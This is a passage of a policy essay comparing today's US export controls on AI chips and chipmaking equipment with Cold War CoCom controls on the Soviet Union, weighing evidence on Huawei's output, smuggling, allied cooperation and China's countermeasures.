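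Critics doubt that the delay justifies the drawbacks of controls. In *H200*, Lewis lists American controls that helped foreign competitors. After Washington restricted satellite exports, European firms developed their own components and advertised satellites that were not subject to American rules. Turkey built a successful drone industry after Washington refused to sell it drones. Lewis accepts that controls can make an opponent's weapons more expensive and less capable, but argues that the effect is too small to give the United States an advantage.

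His satellite example has some support, since Lind and Mastanduno cite a fall in American firms' share of the world market from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. His claim about machine tools is weaker. He says stricter controls after the Soviet propeller affair drove American toolmakers out of business, but does not consider other causes.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that computing power depended almost entirely on hardware during the Cold War, whereas developers can now improve AI models through better algorithms and design. The article recommends supplementing chip controls with limits on large training runs, on access to finished models and on who can use powerful systems through the cloud.

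### Who supplies the goods

Soviet buyers refused by one Western manufacturer could often find another. After Toshiba Machine turned down one order, for example, a French firm apparently filled it. But only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Each costs more than $100 million, and one in an Intel factory weighs 165 tons. A smuggler could not easily move such a machine or keep it running without ASML's help.

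Finished AI chips are easier to divert than the machines that make them, so a concentrated supply protects them less. Nvidia dominates the supply, but it sells millions of chips, and they pass through server builders and resellers on the way to the user.

The suppliers are also in several countries. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, written early in Trump's second term, notes that the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all control essential parts of the supply chain. When Washington announced some restrictions before its partners did, Chinese firms used the gap to stockpile ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has used such machines to make processors for Huawei.

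### Can China replace what it can't buy?

Soviet factories often failed to spread or improve the technology they obtained, but Chinese firms have a much better record. Lind and Mastanduno point to solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, where China learned from abroad and now supplies about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and about 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. Huawei has recruited engineers from ASML and other leading equipment makers for a research centre with 30,000 employees. The Soviet Union never had comparable access to foreign talent.

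Chips have been harder for China to produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's output will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or about 6 percent using Epoch's highest estimate for Huawei and lowest for Nvidia. Huawei's best processor, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

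The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack memory chips on top of one another and place the stack beside the processor, so that data can reach it quickly. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects them to finish that stockpile in 2026. It divides Huawei's output for the year by the memory each processor uses:

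| Source of memory | Processor | Units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

About a third of the processors would therefore use foreign memory that Huawei could no longer legally buy. Even the 240,000 with Chinese HBM are uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its source. According to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, has begun producing an advanced type of memory in small quantities. A memory shortage has sharply raised CXMT's profits,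 giving it money to expand (Wang, 2026, *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*).

Rising prices also suggest that AI chips are scarce in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed prices of $20,000 for the card and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which gave the B300 about 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar. At Huawei's reported price, the advantage is about six times if the B300's price has not changed. Export controls are not the only cause of the memory shortage, however, since Nvidia faces rising memory costs too.

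More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM:

gap in computing output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of nearly 200 times. By 2028 its memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times because its processors improve faster, so the total is still about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied it in 2028, its computing output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

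These forecasts depend on plans that could change. Estimates of past output also differ widely. Miller cites congressional testimony by the US commerce secretary that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The lower number may leave out processors that Huawei assembled from parts made abroad, but Miller does not say what it covers.

Huawei's software is another weakness. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors, but it could not complete the training even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. The Soviet bloc also found that a computer was hard to use without the support that normally came with it. But Chinese AI companies are demanding customers whose complaints may help Huawei improve its software, whereas Soviet ministries never helped their suppliers in this way.

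Miller cites press reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025, partly because state-owned firms had bought them for political reasons and managed them badly. If so, some Chinese buyers resembled the Soviet ministries that competed for computers they could not use well.

### What China can do in return

Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Lind and Mastanduno, so their companies have more to lose from export controls than companies did under CoCom. The chairman of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory manufacturer with factories in China, said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

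China also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and several other minerals that manufacturers need. It introduced export controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October, then suspended some of these controls after Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a deal. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Later that month it extended a separate suspension, which covers mineral exports to the United States, until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

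Washington made concessions in the same truce. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper report, says that the United States extended its own suspension of a rule applying export controls to the affiliates of firms on the Entity List. Without such a rule, a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. China's bargaining power may therefore have helped to keep a gap open for front companies. The Soviet Union could offer gas and grain contracts, but it had no comparable hold over the materials that Western electronics factories needed.

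China would also lose sales by cutting off these minerals, and foreign manufacturers would look for other suppliers. Repeated short suspensions let China maintain the threat without taking the full losses of a cutoff.

### A rule in place of a committee

CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once. American officials now negotiate with governments one by one, and rely on the foreign direct product rule where those governments won't act. The rule extends American law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from either. For example, a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines to make a processor for a Chinese company needs an American licence to deliver it if the rule covers that kind of processor or that customer. This holds even if the design is Chinese and the processor contains no American parts.

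Lind and Mastanduno date the rule to 1959, but recent administrations have made it much more powerful. In December 2024 BIS extended it to foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any American chip. BIS counted a chip as American if it was made with American machines, a definition that according to CSIS covers practically every chip in the world. A related rule limits the share of American content a foreign product can contain before US controls apply. In October 2023 BIS reduced that limit to zero for some advanced lithography equipment.

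The foreign direct product rule does part of what CoCom did, and does it faster because Washington can restrict a foreign factory's sales without waiting for other governments to agree. But the rule does not make foreign customs officers inspect crates or give American officials reliable information about a factory's customers. It did not keep TSMC's dies from reaching Huawei, for example. It also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to stop using American technology, although few of them can do so in advanced chips today.

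CSIS found that most allies can add items to their national control lists. The Netherlands did this for lithography machines in 2023, under an EU provision on public security, and Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a law dating from 1949. But no ally had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU also had no equivalent of the Entity List, and had to use sanctions law to single out a company. Even so, CSIS concluded that missing powers explained only part of the difference between American and allied controls. Governments also needed enough enforcement staff and the will to act.

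Allies' will to restrict exports is weaker than it was in the Cold War, when CoCom's members belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China. It has repeatedly tightened controls on ASML under American pressure, but its government is now resisting the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they failed to do so, the United States would restrict their manufacturers itself.

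Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) adds that the bill covers servicing and would require the Commerce Department to extend the controls. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has a reason to publicise the quarrel, but the Dutch objections are on the public record. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that if the bill passed he would ask Washington not to enforce it. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" a week later, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). In late November Congress was still negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

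President Reagan's pipeline sanctions caused a similar dispute in 1982, and allied governments defied them. Defiance would be riskier for ASML, because its machines depend on American components and it sells to American chipmakers. The threat may therefore win compliance, but it could also persuade European governments to help their firms do without American suppliers. Chen (2026) reported in *US bid to extend China tech curbs* that President Emmanuel Macron of France, speaking beside Jetten, called for European solidarity against economic pressure.

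### Would a new CoCom help?

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed a successor to CoCom called "CoCom's daughter". They argue that democracies coordinated their export controls effectively after Russia invaded Ukraine and could build a permanent body to restrict exports to Russia, China and other authoritarian states. The body would also respond to human rights abuses and protect supply chains.

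The Wassenaar Arrangement can't easily do this because adding an item to its list requires the consent of every participant, including Russia, and can take up to three years. Some like-minded countries have therefore begun to coordinate controls informally in what CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one".

Lind and Mastanduno oppose a formal new body. They argue that it would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China, and that some might refuse to join. The United States might then punish those that did, which would damage the alliances the body was meant to strengthen. They also expect broader aims to weaken agreement on controlling strictly military goods. Galeev and Sastry want stronger multilateral institutions because they credit cooperation for whatever success CoCom had.

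Lind and Mastanduno's objection is more convincing against a large public alliance than against a small working group. CoCom began as a small, secretive group. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could similarly agree to announce controls on the same day. Doing so earlier would have prevented some of China's stockpiling. They would still have to agree on what to control, and the Dutch government says it will not accept a list dictated by the United States.

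### How quickly the goods lose value

A milling machine or bearing grinder could serve a Soviet factory for many years, but AI chips fall behind much sooner. By Epoch's median estimate, all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equal about 3 percent of the computing capacity it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. If Nvidia's annual output approaches 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, as Epoch projects, the same chips would equal less than 1 percent of that year's production. Buyers who want to keep up have to continue smuggling, and each new order gives investigators another chance to catch them.

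Delay is also more damaging when products improve quickly. The Cyber 172 took more than five years to reach China, and AI chips would go through several generations in that time.

But a chip that has fallen behind can still do the same calculations. Lind and Mastanduno report that China's military has used restricted chips to model nuclear weapons and stealth technology. They also report that the Academy of Engineering Physics, a blacklisted research institution, obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips of kinds widely sold online. Lewis recalls that American limits on computer speed in the 1990s quickly became outdated, and that buyers could get round them by combining slower chips. Relative decline matters most if the aim is to keep China from matching the largest American AI systems, and less if the aim is to stop a weapons laboratory from running a simulation that needs a fixed amount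 of computing.

Better algorithms let old chips do more, which supports Chatham House's argument. But companies with newer chips can usually adopt the same algorithms, so these may help everyone without closing the gap. Chipmaking machines stay useful longer than chips do. The deep ultraviolet machines that China stockpiled can produce new processors for years, so mistakes in controlling machines are harder to correct than mistakes in controlling chips.

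### Does leakage prove failure?

The number of chips smuggled into China isn't enough on its own to judge whether export controls failed, because their effect also depends on how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. If a company smuggles in 300 banned chips but would have bought 1,000 without the controls, they reduced its purchases by 700. If it would have bought only 350, they reduced its purchases by just 50.

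Leakage amounts to failure only if the controls were meant to stop every chip, or if buyers obtained nearly as many chips as they would have bought legally, at a similar price and without serious delay. Lind and Mastanduno have good evidence of leakage, but not of either condition. Their claim that controls also push China to develop its own technology is a stronger argument, because it would mean that even a successful embargo could do harm in the long run.

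FDD answers that China's campaign for self-sufficiency began before the American controls. China created a national chip fund in 2014 and set targets in its "Made in China 2025" plan the next year. This is true, but the controls could still have sped up the campaign by forcing Chinese companies to buy Huawei processors instead of Nvidia's. Miller's article in AI Frontiers gives better evidence for FDD's view. Western governments did not restrict the machines for making older types of chips, and Chinese production of those chips grew so much that Western firms invested less. This suggests that China would have expanded advanced chipmaking faster if it could have bought the best machines.

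FDD makes the opposite mistake when it claims that smuggling "proves that export controls bite". A black market shows that some buyers can't get what they want legally, but it may supply them with almost everything they need. If small and large black markets both count as evidence that the controls work, no amount of smuggling could count against them. To support its claim, FDD would need to show how far the controls had reduced total purchases or raised prices. FDD also wrote in 2025 that smuggled chips arrived in small, irregular batches that could not support large systems. The Supermicro indictment of March 2026 alleges a scheme involving thousands of servers, which would contradict FDD's description if prosecutors prove the allegation.

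### Does Soviet backwardness prove success?

Historians have not managed to determine how much of the Soviet lag was due to CoCom and how much to central planning. Applying the Soviet case to China would require evidence that an embargo can hold back an economy that central planning is not already holding back. If planning caused most of the Soviet lag, CoCom's apparent success is a poor guide to how an embargo would affect an economy that innovates well.

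Lind and Mastanduno's argument has the same difficulty. They write that the Soviet Union was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself", and infer that controls will do less to a more capable China. But a capable industry can also lose more when it can't buy a machine, because it would have used the machine well. Miller believes that SMIC, for example, would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips if it had had free access to extreme ultraviolet machines. This is one historian's hypothetical judgement, and it assumes that SMIC could have mastered the machines and that the Chinese government would have paid for many more. Still, it compares China's actual position with what it might have been under open trade, which measuring the Soviet lag cannot do.

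China's skill therefore increases the immediate harm from losing a machine and shortens the time before Chinese firms can build a replacement. The research on East Germany suggests that a leak may also be worth more to China than it was to the Soviet Union, because industries already close to Western standards gained the most from stolen information.
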